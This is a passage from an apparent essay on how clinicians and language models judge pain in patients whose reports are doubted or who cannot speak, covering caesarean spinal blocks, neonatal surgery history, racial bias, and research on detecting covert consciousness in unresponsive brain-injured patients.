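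A good test result lowers the chance of pain but does not exclude it. In a 1990 study that Marchesi and colleagues cite, about half the women felt pain from their internal organs, and the height of the block was not significantly associated with this pain. An anaesthetist who replies "but I tested it" to a woman in pain is therefore relying too heavily on the test. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2024) advises that what the patient reports feeling should override the anaesthetist's or surgeon's assessment of the block.

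If the woman reports pain, the surgeon should pause if possible and resume only when she is comfortable. A pause is harder when she is bleeding heavily or the baby is short of oxygen. The anaesthetist looks for the cause, because pain and panic are treated with different drugs.

An epidural catheter makes it easy to add more local anaesthetic. Chloroprocaine takes effect in about three to four minutes and lidocaine in five to ten, and mixing in bicarbonate speeds up both. A single spinal injection leaves no catheter, so the usual choice is a small intravenous dose of a fast, short-acting opioid such as fentanyl. All opioids cross the placenta and may slow the baby's breathing. Ketamine is the society's second choice, partly because it can cause hallucinations. Nitrous oxide mainly relieves anxiety. British guidance also includes injecting local anaesthetic into the wound once the baby is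 out.

The American society warns that sedation does not treat pain and cannot replace general anaesthesia. But Marchesi and colleagues describe a study of 9,989 caesareans across 31 European countries in which anaesthetists gave midazolam, a sedative with no direct effect on pain, more often than any other extra drug. A sedated woman may also complain less, which makes it harder to tell that she needs other treatment.

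The last step is general anaesthesia. Under the British guidance, anaesthetists should offer it without delay if pain persists, and severe pain before the baby is born is likely to require it. Anaesthetists have long feared it in pregnancy because the woman may inhale stomach contents, or the anaesthetist may fail to insert a breathing tube. Nixon and colleagues argue that such complications are now extremely rare, while pain is very common and can cause post-traumatic stress disorder. More than a third of the doctors in the South African survey were uncomfortable converting a spinal to general anaesthesia, although their work required the skill.

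Pain during a caesarean is now the most common reason for successful legal claims against British obstetric anaesthetists. In 33% of the claims in one review, the woman said that the anaesthetist had not acknowledged or believed her pain, had refused to accept that the block was inadequate, or had not offered general anaesthesia in time. Susanna remembered looking up at "someone who was convinced that the block would be working". Such confidence is a reasonable prior because most spinals work, but it becomes biased when a patient's report of pain cannot change it.

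### How doctors came to discount pain

Into the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies, especially premature ones, with little or no pain relief. A common method combined nitrous oxide with a drug that paralyses the muscles, and some babies received only the paralysing drug. Doctors did this because they believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature for pain, that crying and pulling away were reflexes, and that the child would not remember the operation anyway. They also feared that anaesthetic drugs would stop the breathing or heart of a small, sick baby.

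That last fear, about the danger of treatment, had some basis but had no bearing on whether the baby was in pain. The belief about reflexes ruled out crying as evidence of pain, and a paralysed baby could not cry anyway.

Jeffrey Lawson was born prematurely in 1985 and had heart surgery in Washington. The anaesthetist gave him pancuronium, which paralyses the muscles, and nothing for pain. His mother, Jill Lawson, learned this only after he had died. She began to campaign, and newspapers reported the story in 1986.

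In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a randomised trial in *The Lancet* of sixteen premature babies having surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received nitrous oxide and a paralysing drug, and half also received fentanyl. The babies without fentanyl released far more stress hormones and had more trouble with their circulation and metabolism afterwards.

The hormone measurements proved only nociception, so a sceptic could still deny that the babies felt anything. But the trial undermined the safety argument, because the babies who went without the opioid did worse. The same year, the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that doctors should not withhold anaesthesia solely because of a baby's age or supposedly immature cortex. Doctors changed their practice, although nobody had settled what a premature baby experiences.

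Adults who can speak clearly also have trouble getting doctors to believe them, some more than others. *Beyond Binary Audits* (Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of American emergency departments in which Black patients in acute pain were almost 40% less likely than White patients to receive any pain relief, and Hispanic patients were 30% less likely. Young and Matthews cite a study in which 60% of women and 67% of men received some pain relief in an emergency department, although they reported similar levels of pain.

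In 2016 Hoffman and colleagues tested one possible cause. They gave 222 White medical students and residents two written cases, one about a Black patient and one about a White patient, and asked them to rate each patient's pain and recommend treatment. The trainees also judged statements about racial differences in biology, some of them false, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Half accepted at least one false statement. These trainees rated the Black patient's pain lower than the White patient's and made less accurate recommendations. Those who rejected the false statements showed no racial bias in treatment.

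This is the nearest human parallel to DeTure's conjecture. A general belief about a kind of body was associated with a worse judgement about one patient, and a colleague who read only the recommendation would have seen no mention of skin. Hoffman and colleagues found a correlation; they did not induce the beliefs and test their effect. They also used written cases, so no patient could protest.

*All Too Human*, by Mitchell (2024), describes a repeat of the experiment with two language models. Google's Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false beliefs and OpenAI's GPT-4 accepted 9%, compared with 12% for the human trainees. Both models, like the trainees, rated Black patients' pain lower.

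### What language models do with a pain rating

Young and Matthews tested whether newer models share this bias. They first gave six short cases, including a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone, to four small models that hospitals can run on their own computers. They asked each model for "your assessment of the patient's true pain" from 0 to 10, and for a choice of drug.

In a pilot version, each case included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 returned that number every time, Google's Gemma 3 in 83.3% of responses, and Mistral's Ministral 3 in 60.8%. A copied number can't show whether a model treats people differently, so Young and Matthews replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a leg.

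The pilot gives only limited reassurance that models take account of what patients report, because a model can copy a rating without believing it. If a model believed the patient, the report would affect its recommendation, and the model would keep relying on the report when other evidence conflicted with it. The pilot couldn't test whether models would do the latter, because it included little evidence against the ratings.

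When Young and Matthews replaced the patients' pain ratings with descriptions of behaviour, the models' average pain scores fell by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The share of responses that recommended a strong opioid barely changed in three of the models, falling from 49–53% to 47–51%. It dropped sharply only in Gemma 3, from 47% to 29%. For most of these models, the patient's rating seems to have affected the pain score much more than the recommended treatment. The comparison is rough, because the added descriptions could also have affected the responses.

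For the main test, Young and Matthews widened the panel to 24 configurations of 17 models, including inexpensive commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A configuration is one model with one setting for how much it reasons before it answers. Besides the six original cases, most configurations also answered 50 more cases that a clinician had written for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain. Each case appeared in eight versions that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name.

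Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, enough for some striking differences to appear by chance. They therefore limited the false discovery rate, the share of positive results that are wrong, across the whole set. No racial or sex difference remained significant. When they corrected within each configuration separately, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients. The largest difference in pain scores on the clinician's cases was 0.17 points, too small to matter clinically. The opioid results are less precise. On those cases, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid.

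These results conflict with the 2024 experiment. Newer training may have removed the bias, or the short cases and fixed answer format may have hidden it. Either way, the patient's identity mattered far less than the choice of model. With the same 50 cases and the same White male patient, Gemma 3 chose the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 in 93%, even though their average pain scores were nearly the same (7.5 and 7.7).

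The clinician who wrote the 50 cases thought the low dose was right in all of them, though another doctor might reasonably disagree about some. Young and Matthews ran one model, Gemma 3, both on their own computer and through an online service. The online copy recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often, though the two copies scored pain almost the same.

### How the answer options change the dose

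Roy and colleagues found that the wording of the question also affects the models' answers. They took ten Q-Pain cases about pain after surgery and asked four models whether to prescribe an opioid and how much. The original question offered a low dose (one week's supply) and a high dose (four weeks' supply). They then added a two-week option and "none of the above" without changing the patient description. The clinician's answer was the low dose in every case. The table shows how often each model chose the low dose, with and without passages from treatment guidelines in the prompt.

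| Model | Two options | Four options | Two options, with guidelines | Four options, with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 68% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 59% | 95% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 15% | 0% | 88% | 63% |

On average, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points without guidelines and by 14 with them. Two of the models lost no accuracy when given the guidelines, but GPT-4o-mini lost more with them than without. The guidelines also introduced a sensitivity to passage order. GPT-5.4 agreed to prescribe in 86% of cases when Roy and colleagues reversed the order of the passages, compared with 99% when the order was random.

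The models' tendency to choose the middle dose looks similar to shoppers' tendency to pick the middle of three prices. In a version of the test with more detail about each patient's medical history, Roy and colleagues changed the middle option from two weeks to three. The models then chose it about 7 percentage points less often on average, so its length mattered as well as its position. They ran each prompt only once, so some of the changes may be noise. In Young and Matthews' study, Ministral 3 changed its decision about a strong opioid in about one in six pairs of answers to the same question.

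A doctor who types "low or high?" may therefore get different advice from one who types "low, medium or high?" about the same patient. An effect this large could easily hide any influence of a model's trained beliefs about consciousness, or be mistaken for such an influence.

### When a note or a machine contradicts the patient

In real medical records, a patient's pain rating often appears alongside someone else's opinion of the patient. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, examined how such opinions affect nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They altered up to 21 words, phrases or sentences to express doubt, blame or contempt, but kept the test results and vital signs the same. To express doubt, for example, they might change "still has 10/10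 pain" to "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

Stigmatising language in the patient's note moved all nine models towards less treatment. One sentence was enough to change their decisions, and more sentences had a larger effect. Doubt about the patient's symptoms reduced treatment more than blame or contempt did. The patient's race, sex and age mattered much less. The change was greatest for fibromyalgia, which no blood test or scan can confirm, and Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had fewer objective facts to use. More reasoning before the answer reduced the bias but did not remove it. Asking a model to rewrite the note in neutral language before answering was less effective.

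Both sentences about the patient rate his pain as 10 out of 10. A model asked only for his pain level could answer 10 in both cases and appear to accept his report, yet still recommend a weaker drug after the note expressing doubt.

A sceptical note can be useful evidence, because a doctor who has seen a patient many times may have good grounds for doubt. More treatment is also not always better, although Huang and colleagues' scoring assumes that it is. But the word "insists" conveys doubt without giving any reason for it, so a model that lowers treatment because of that word is adopting a colleague's prior without any information about its basis.

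A machine's reading can also conflict with a patient's report. In *The doctor will polygraph you now* (2024), Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues asked ten models to decide whether patients smoked. Developers have since replaced most of those models, but the study is the closest published experiment to a conflict between a patient and a monitor. The researchers took voice recordings from 17 patients who had voice or breathing disorders and had never smoked, then used a language model to generate 51 similar sets of voice measurements. Every prompt stated that the patient had no history of smoking.

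Given the patient's word and the voice measurements, five of the ten models reported that the measurements influenced them more in most cases. Anibal and colleagues then added a prediction, supposedly from another AI system, that the patient was 95% likely to be a smoker. Nine of the ten models gave more weight to the measurements and the prediction than to the patient's word in more than 90% of cases. GPT-4 went from calling none of the patients smokers to calling all of them smokers. Adding the patients' medical history, which could explain their unusual voices, helped a few models and made little difference to the rest.

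The prompt also stated that the other AI system was right 71% of the time for women. Its published error rates imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. If one in ten patients who deny smoking actually smoke (an invented figure), a positive result raises the probability that a patient smokes from 10% to only about 22%. A careful adviser would still have called most of these patients non-smokers. However, the prompt gave the models a figure of 95% for the individual patient, and they may have taken it at face value.

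The smoking result is hard to apply to pain because people have reasons to hide smoking, and a blood test can detect it. Patients can tell that they are in pain better than any instrument can, so a model might rightly discount a denial of smoking and still accept a report of pain. Neither Young and Matthews nor Huang and colleagues tested a case in which a monitor contradicted a patient's report of pain.

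### A report that conflicts with a monitor

Suppose a woman is having a planned caesarean under a spinal block. The anaesthetist has tested the block and found it good. Just before the baby is born, she says it hurts and rates the pain at 8. A monitor that estimates nociception from small changes in her heartbeat shows a low reading. The anaesthetist asks an AI whether the woman needs more pain relief.

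Before she speaks, the chance that she is in pain is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. That figure lies within the published range, but the other probabilities here are invented. When asked, 80% of women in pain report it, and 4% of women who feel only tugging or fear also report pain. Her report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the odds to 20 to 9, a probability of 69%.

The monitor gives a low reading for 40% of women in pain and 80% of women who are not. It can miss pain because a spinal block may slow the heart, and so may a drug that anaesthetists often give to keep up blood pressure. If the reading and the report are independent pieces of evidence, a low reading halves the odds that she is in pain to 10 to 9, which still makes pain slightly more likely than not.

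Two other advisers see the same patient. One distrusts reports of feelings and gives her report a ratio of only 2. The other believes patients but trusts the monitor far too much and gives its low reading a ratio of 1/20.

| Adviser | Probability of pain before the report | After the report | After the monitor reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs both correctly | 10% | 69% | 53% |
| Distrusts the report | 10% | 18% | 10% |
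| Overtrusts the monitor | 10% | 69% | 10% |

Both mistaken advisers end up at 10%, as if the woman had said nothing. They might both give the anaesthetist the sensible-sounding answer that the block tested well, the reading is low and she is probably feeling pressure, so the anaesthetist should reassure her and consider a sedative. The anaesthetist couldn't tell from that answer which mistake the adviser had made. Only the adviser who distrusts the report has the fault that DeTure worries about, and someone could tell the two apart by giving both the same case without the monitor.

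A model could also enter the patient's pain rating of 8 under "pain severity" and still recommend reassurance, and a reviewer who checked only that entry would find nothing wrong.

The right action does not depend much on the exact probability. A short pause does little harm if mother and baby are stable, so it would be worth making even if the probability were 10%. The surgeon stops, and the anaesthetist asks the woman where it hurts and whether the pain is sharp. Because a single spinal injection leaves no catheter for a top-up, the anaesthetist gives fentanyl into a vein, warns the team that the baby may need help with breathing, and asks her again a few minutes later. If she rates the pain at 1 and is comfortable, the surgeon goes on. If she still rates it at 7, the anaesthetist offers her general anaesthesia, whatever the monitor shows.

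## Judging whether an unresponsive patient is conscious and needs pain relief

Unlike a woman having a caesarean, a patient in a vegetative state who has a broken hip can't tell anyone that it hurts, so doctors must also judge whether the patient is conscious at all. A thorough assessment takes days or weeks, but staff have to decide about pain relief on the first day.

### Ruling out other reasons for silence

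Heavy sedation alone can explain why a patient doesn't squeeze a hand when asked. Doctors therefore begin by stopping or reducing drugs that cause drowsiness or paralysis, when this is safe. They also look for treatable illnesses that suppress responses, such as infection, hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain) and seizures that cause no visible movement. These complications are common. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (Cheng, Swarna and colleagues, 2025) reports on 37 comatose patients, of whom 17 caught pneumonia in hospital and 16 developed hydrocephalus.

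When it was safe, the researchers paused sedation for 15 to 30 minutes before each test. Propofol wears off quickly, but midazolam can linger for many hours after a long infusion, so a patient may still be sedated after a short pause.

Doctors cannot remove every obstacle to detecting consciousness. If the injury has left a conscious patient deaf or unable to understand speech, the patient will fail every test that begins with a spoken command.

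### The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised

The next step is a structured bedside examination. International guidelines prefer the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, according to *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024). The scale has six parts, covering hearing, vision, movement, the mouth and speech, communication, and arousal, and the total score ranges from 0 to 23. To test vision, for instance, the examiner slowly moves a mirror in front of the patient's face and watches whether the eyes follow it. To test hearing, the examiner gives the same command four times, and the patient must clearly obey at least three times.

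The diagnosis depends on which items the patient passes, not on the total score. Following a mirror with the eyes is enough for a diagnosis of minimally conscious state, even if the patient fails every other item.

Repeating a command helps rule out movements that follow it by chance, but it is less reliable when the patient is restless. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient's arm moves by itself in half of the ten-second periods after a command. The patient would still appear to obey at least three of four commands 31% of the time. Examiners therefore watch the patient at rest first and ask for a movement that the patient seldom makes spontaneously.

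Doctors who examine patients without such a scale often miss signs of awareness. In 2009 Schnakers and colleagues used the scale to re-examine 44 patients whose medical teams had agreed on a diagnosis of vegetative state, and found that 18 of them (41%) were minimally conscious. *Advancing the detection of hidden awareness following severe brain injury* reports a different measure, that doctors misdiagnose roughly 40% of minimally conscious patients as unresponsive. A family just told that a relative is in a vegetative state needs the 2009 figure, because it estimates how often that diagnosis is wrong.

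A single examination with the scale is not enough either, because patients' responsiveness fluctuates. Wannez and colleagues reported in 2017 that one assessment gave the wrong diagnosis in 36% of patients, compared with the result of six assessments. They recommended at least five assessments within about two weeks.

### Testing for covert consciousness

If repeated examinations find no response to commands, a specialised centre can check for a response in the patient's brain activity. The tennis test of 2006 used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow brain cell activity. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* describes versions in which the patient imagines visiting home as well as playing tennis. EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, allows a similar test at the bedside, usually with imagined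 or attempted hand movements. Researchers separately classify patients whose brains process speech but show no sign of following an instruction.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues ran the largest study of these tests. They pooled results from 353 adults with disorders of consciousness, collected at six centres between 2006 and 2023. Every patient had a Coma Recovery Scale-Revised examination and, within seven days of it, a command test by fMRI, EEG or both. The examiners did not know the brain test results.

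| Bedside diagnosis | Follows commands at the bedside? | Patients | Responded on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | No | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious state minus | No | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious state plus | Usually | 77 | 26 (34%) |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | Usually | 35 | 17 (49%) |

Of the 241 patients who followed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed commands in the brain tests. The widely quoted "one in four" comes from this result.

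In the lower half of the table, 69 of the 112 patients (62%) whom examiners had seen obey commands or heard speak intelligibly failed the brain tests. One likely reason is that the tests are harder than squeezing a hand, because the patient has to remember the instruction and keep imagining for minutes. The centres had also set their criteria to avoid false positives, which led to more misses. Even among healthy volunteers, the share who responded ranged from 70 to 100% across studies.

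Hawkins describes a woman who failed an fMRI test but later recovered enough to report that she had understood the task and tried to do it. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unaware.

It is harder to establish how often the tests give a positive result in someone who is unaware. Studies of healthy volunteers can't measure this, and researchers have no group of awake, brain-injured patients who everyone agrees are unconscious. If the tests gave no false positives and missed the same share of covert responders as of visible ones, about 65% of the unresponsive patients could follow commands. This rough estimate is probably too high, but it shows that the true share could be far from the 25% who tested positive.

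There are other reasons to be cautious about the study's results. The rate of covert responses ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. Patients who had both fMRI and EEG responded more often (46%) than those who had only fMRI (18%) or only EEG (13%), yet the two tests agreed on individual patients barely more often than chance. They may detect different abilities, patients may fluctuate between tests, or some positive results may be due to chance. The sample was also not random. Most patients had survived for months and reached a research centre.

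The European Academy of Neurology recommends using EEG and fMRI whenever feasible and classifying each patient at the highest level of consciousness that any test indicates. This rule makes doctors less likely to miss a conscious patient, but each added test is another chance to classify an unconscious patient as conscious. Other guidelines recommend more research before hospitals use the tests routinely.

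Another kind of test requires no cooperation from the patient. Researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure the complexity of its electrical response, which is lower in dreamless sleep and under many anaesthetics. Cheng and colleagues cite a study that calibrated this measure on people whose state of consciousness was known and then found high complexity in 9 of 43 unresponsive patients. Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues write in *Covert consciousness* that researchers interpret such complexity as evidence of consciousness "to varying degrees". The test cannot show what the patient hears or understands.

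The bedside examination is still needed when brain tests are available. In an fMRI study that Hawkins cites, one patient diagnosed as being in a vegetative state followed commands in the scanner, and a more rigorous bedside examination then found signs of the minimally conscious state. That examination costs less than fMRI and would have been enough to correct the diagnosis.

### Machine learning on EEG

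An EEG is too noisy for a doctor to spot an attempted hand movement by eye, so researchers use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples. The best-known study, by Claassen and colleagues (2019), tested 104 unresponsive patients in one intensive care unit soon after their brain injuries.

Birch (2023) explains the method in *Medical AI, Inductive Risk, and the Communication of Uncertainty*. Researchers repeatedly told each patient either to keep opening and closing a hand or to stop. For each patient separately, a program learned to tell from the EEG which command they had just given, using 48 trials. If the program was right more often than chance would explain, the researchers concluded that the patient's brain was responding to the commands.

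The guesses passed this test in 16 patients (15%). The significance threshold was 5%, so a patient who ignored the commands would still pass about one time in twenty. With 104 patients, about five should pass by chance, as Claassen and colleagues acknowledged in the supplement to their paper. Five out of 16 gives an expected false discovery rate of 31%, but nobody can determine how many responsive patients the test missed.

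Birch suspects that even 31% is too low, because the researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the milder of two standard corrections for patients with several recordings. That concern seems overstated. For a patient who never responds, the procedure still limits the chance of any false positive to about 5%, provided the recordings meet its statistical assumptions. It is more lenient than the other correction only for patients who respond in some recordings but not others, and a false positive matters less in those patients.

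The result can depend entirely on the choice of statistical method. In 2011 Cruse and colleagues reported that 3 of 16 unresponsive patients followed commands on EEG. In 2013 Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the same data, without new examinations of the patients. They used a different method of checking the program's EEG classifications and a stricter statistical correction, and none of the three results was still positive. Cruse and colleagues rejected the criticism.

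### A camera that tracks the pores of the face

Cheng and colleagues looked for movement instead of brain activity. Their system, SeeMe, uses a camera at the end of the bed and software that follows individual pores to within about 0.2 millimetres. Headphones play "open your eyes", "stick out your tongue" or "show me a smile" ten times, with 30 to 45 seconds between commands. SeeMe counts a video as positive if the relevant part of the face moves after at least three of the ten commands.

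SeeMe detected responses around the eyes in 30 of 36 patients, while clinicians saw 25 of the 36 open their eyes to a voice or spontaneously. On average, SeeMe detected eye movement 9.1 days after the injury and clinicians 13.2 days after it. Among the 30 patients, SeeMe was earlier than clinicians in 16, on the same day in 11 and later in three. Breathing tubes often hid the mouth, but SeeMe detected mouth responses in 16 of the 17 patients with usable videos. In seven patients for whom a comparison was possible, it did so an average of 8.3 days before clinicians.

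Patients in a vegetative state also open their eyes, so the case for awareness depends on whether the movement fits the command. To check this, the researchers trained a second program to identify the command from the movement alone. It was right for 81% of the eye commands, 47% of the smile commands and 37% of the tongue commands. Guessing among three commands would be right 33% of the time, so the tongue result adds almost no evidence of awareness.

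Cheng and colleagues have not yet measured SeeMe's sensitivity (the share of responsive patients it detects) or its specificity (the share of unresponsive patients it correctly identifies as unresponsive). To see why specificity matters, suppose a random twitch meets the criteria after 10% of commands, a figure invented for illustration. A video of ten commands would be positive by chance 7% of the time. The researchers analysed about seven eye videos per patient, so roughly 40% of entirely unaware patients would have at least one positive video.

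The best evidence against such a pessimistic reading comes from five patients in whom SeeMe found responses, although clinicians never saw them follow a command during the study. Three of the five regained consciousness before leaving hospital. The other two did not, and Cheng and colleagues accept that these two may have been false positives.

Claassen, who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that returning consciousness is "almost like a flickering light bulb" (*AI Spots Hidden Signs of Consciousness in Comatose Patients before Doctors Do*). If so, a camera and a clinician can be expected to disagree sometimes, even when neither has made a mistake.

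### A tone that patients control

In October 2026 Claassen's team at Columbia University published further work in the journal *Brain*. *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) describes their brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into a signal for a machine. The patient hears a beeping tone, and a recorded voice asks them to change its pitch by trying to open and close their hands. A bedside computer analyses the EEG in real time and adjusts the tone, while the voice gives encouragement. Because patients hear the effect of their efforts, they can learn to produce a clearer signal.

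The team tested 41 unresponsive patients within days of their brain injuries. About one in three controlled the tone, including every patient whom a separate examination had found to be covertly conscious. That agreement is encouraging, but Columbia's announcement gives no false-positive rate. If other patients succeeded but showed no covert consciousness on the separate examination, either that examination missed it or the tone moved by chance.

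Controlling a tone is also far from answering "Are you in pain?" Claassen hopes patients will be able to answer that question, and relatives asked for a way to detect pain and hunger. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* describes an earlier fMRI study in which one patient correctly answered five of six questions about his life by imagining himself playing tennis for yes and moving around his house for no.

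*Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* reports a larger attempt with an EEG interface. A program decoded imagined movements better than chance in 31 of 42 patients (73.8%). Eleven of the 42 were locked in and therefore known to be conscious, so at least 20 of the other 31 patients succeeded, a far higher share than Bodien and colleagues found. The tasks were repeated over several sessions, which gives patients more opportunities to respond but also makes false positives more likely. Unresponsive patients also did slightly better than minimally conscious ones when answering questions, the reverse of what their diagnoses would predict.

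If such an interface becomes reliable, a patient could report pain directly. Until then, a single "no" to a question about pain could mean that nothing hurts, that the patient lost concentration, or that the computer misread the signal. Staff would need to repeat the question and also ask questions with known answers.

### The threshold as a value judgement

Someone must choose the threshold at which each of these programs reports that a patient is responding. The EEG program, for example, guesses commands with an accuracy that varies continuously from patient to patient. A stricter threshold misses more responsive patients but labels fewer unresponsive patients as responsive. Birch argues that statistics alone can't determine the right compromise, because it depends on how bad each error would be, so the choice is a value judgement.

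Claassen and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.05, whereas geneticists who search the whole genome for links to a disease use 0.00000005 because they run so many tests. Birch thinks the team chose their methods because they feared abandoning a conscious patient more than raising false hope, not because they were careless.

Birch argues that families and patients differ on whether missing a conscious patient is worse than wrongly judging a patient to be conscious. Doctors can often stop a ventilator only during the early days, before the patient can breathe unaided. If a false positive persuades relatives to wait, the only way to let the patient die may then be to stop tube feeding, which takes much longer and distresses families. Some people would accept that risk for any chance of recovery, while others would dread it. In the United States, a change of diagnosis can also affect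 what a court permits.

A fixed threshold applies the researchers' answer to every patient. Birch objects that this answer may reflect values the patient doesn't share, and that relatives have no opportunity to find this out.

### Telling the family

Relatives can hardly choose a statistical correction, but Birch warns that giving them the false discovery rate instead is misleading. A rate of 31% across all positive results does not mean that each patient's positive result has a 31% chance of being wrong, because some results are much stronger than others.

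Birch proposes that the software should report the strength of each patient's evidence. It would start from the p-value, the probability of guesses at least this accurate if the patient were not responding. A formula converts this into an upper limit on the likelihood ratio:

maximum likelihood ratio = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

Here e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. A p-value of 0.05 gives at most 2.5, and a p-value of 0.001 gives at most 53. Birch estimates from the 2019 study that about 10% of such patients respond. With that prior, the probability of responding is at most 21% for the patient with a p-value of 0.05 and at most 86% for the patient with a p-value of 0.001. A report that used the usual threshold could label both simply as positive.

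The clinician would enter the prior, and a tiny prior can cancel almost any evidence. Birch recognises this weakness and suggests that professional bodies recommend starting from the highest realistic estimate of how common covert awareness is, and that doctors depart from it only slightly and for stated reasons.

Raising the prior would protect patients from being dismissed as unconscious, but it builds caution into the probability. A family told "60%" will take it as the best estimate and won't know it was raised for safety. It would be clearer to use the most accurate prior available and express caution in the decision, by acting even when the probability is low. The formula also gives only an upper limit, so the true probability could be far lower.

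Birch would also translate each number into standard words. In one sample report, the probability that the patient responded is at most 62%, which is worded as "at most moderately likely". The report adds that this is the probability of responsiveness, not consciousness, and that a conscious patient may fail to respond for many reasons.

Even a clear result can upset families. Hawkins, who counsels such families, writes that some relatives are distressed that the patient may be conscious and suffering, while others find their time at the bedside more meaningful. Professional guidance on how to discuss these results is lacking.

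### What a response means for consciousness

Even a genuine response may not mean that the patient is conscious. Birch mentions an experiment in which sleepers' brains prepared the correct response to spoken words, but the sleepers later reported no experience of this. Birch still counts a response as evidence of consciousness, because a conscious patient is more likely to produce one than an unconscious patient.

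The main scientific theories of consciousness disagree mostly about patients who don't follow commands. Under global workspace theory, a person is conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain makes it available to many other processes, such as memory and speech. An unresponsive patient would therefore feel nothing if a painful stimulus activated only sensory areas. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how richly the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters place it mainly in the back of the cortex. Under this theory, activity there could give a patient experiences even if the patient couldn't carry out any task.

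Bjorn Merker and Jaak Panksepp developed theories that place basic feeling in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. If they are right, a patient whose cortex is largely destroyed might still feel pain. Hawkins cites Panksepp's complaint that the usual view is too centred on the cortex. A negative command test cannot settle this dispute, because a patient with so little cortex would not be expected to imagine playing tennis on request, even if they could feel pain.

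### Looking for signs of pain

Nurses need a quicker tool than a brain scan, such as the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised. It scores a patient's movement, voice and facial expression from 0 to 3 each, for a total of up to 9. For example, pulling a limb away scores 2, reaching a hand towards the painful spot scores 3, a groan scores 1 and a grimace scores 2.

Chatelle and colleagues tested the scale in 2012 by comparing patients' reactions to pressure on a fingernail with their reactions to a harmless touch. A cut-off of 4 points correctly identified 73% of the painful stimuli and 97% of the harmless ones. This result shows that the scale detects nociception, but it cannot show that the patient feels pain, because the researchers had no reports of pain to compare the scores with.

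A conscious patient may still score 0 if paralysis prevents them from reaching for a sore spot or complaining of it. The scale is more useful for following one patient over time. If the score rises whenever nurses turn the patient onto one hip and falls after a painkiller, the hip is probably the source. But a sedating painkiller can also lower the score by making the patient too drowsy to react.

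Brain imaging gives more direct evidence of whether an unresponsive patient feels pain, but it doesn't settle the question. In 2002 Laureys and colleagues gave strong electrical shocks to the wrists of 15 patients in a vegetative state. The midbrain, the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and the first area of cortex to process touch all responded, but this cortical area seemed cut off from the rest of the cortex. Boly and colleagues reported in 2008 that such shocks activated a much wider network in minimally conscious patients, similar to the one activated in healthy volunteers.

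Many doctors concluded that minimally conscious patients need pain relief and that vegetative patients probably feel nothing. The second conclusion assumes that felt pain requires the wider network, which supporters of midbrain theories deny. It also assumes that the diagnosis is correct, although the 2009 study found it wrong in 41% of cases.

Activity in the wider network doesn't prove that a patient is in pain either. In 2016, Salomons and colleagues tested two people born unable to feel pain and saw normal activity in the network when they applied pressure that most people would find painful. Much of the network may respond to anything sudden and important.

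### Surgery in the vegetative state

Patients in a vegetative state sometimes need operations, for instance to drain fluid from the brain or release a shortened tendon. An anaesthetist who believed these patients feel nothing might consider leaving out the anaesthetic.

Some reasons to give pain relief don't depend on whether the patient is conscious. An incision can make an unconscious patient's limbs pull away and can raise the heart rate and blood pressure, which is dangerous after a brain haemorrhage. Premature babies did worse after surgery without fentanyl than with it, which is a reason to give it whether or not they felt pain.

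The right dose is harder to judge, because the anaesthetist can't question the patient before or after the operation. Monitors that estimate the depth of anaesthesia from EEG are unreliable here because engineers calibrated them on people with healthy brains. An injured brain may produce slow waves on its own, so the monitor may show deep anaesthesia before the patient has received any drug. Injecting local anaesthetic around the wound or the nerves avoids part of this problem, since it blocks signals from the wound without sedating the patient.

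### Pain relief by default

Hawkins argues that doctors should strongly consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, including those who fail the tests for covert consciousness. Diagnoses are often wrong, the tests miss many conscious patients, and scientists disagree about which parts of the brain are necessary for pain. Birch says that relieving pain and explaining to the patient what is happening are easy precautions to take.

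Pain relief is not always low-risk. Besides the risk to breathing, opioids cause drowsiness, and Hawkins warns that they may conflict with rehabilitation, which needs an alert patient. Drowsiness also makes patients fail the examinations described above. A doctor may give an opioid because the patient might be conscious, see fewer responses the next day, and conclude that the patient is unconscious. If that conclusion affects the prognosis, the opioid could contribute to a decision to stop life-sustaining treatment.

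Paracetamol, local anaesthetic, a change of position or treatment of a stiff muscle may relieve pain with little or no sedation. Staff may still need an opioid for severe pain, and they should review the dose as the patient's condition changes.

### How the prior decides after a negative test

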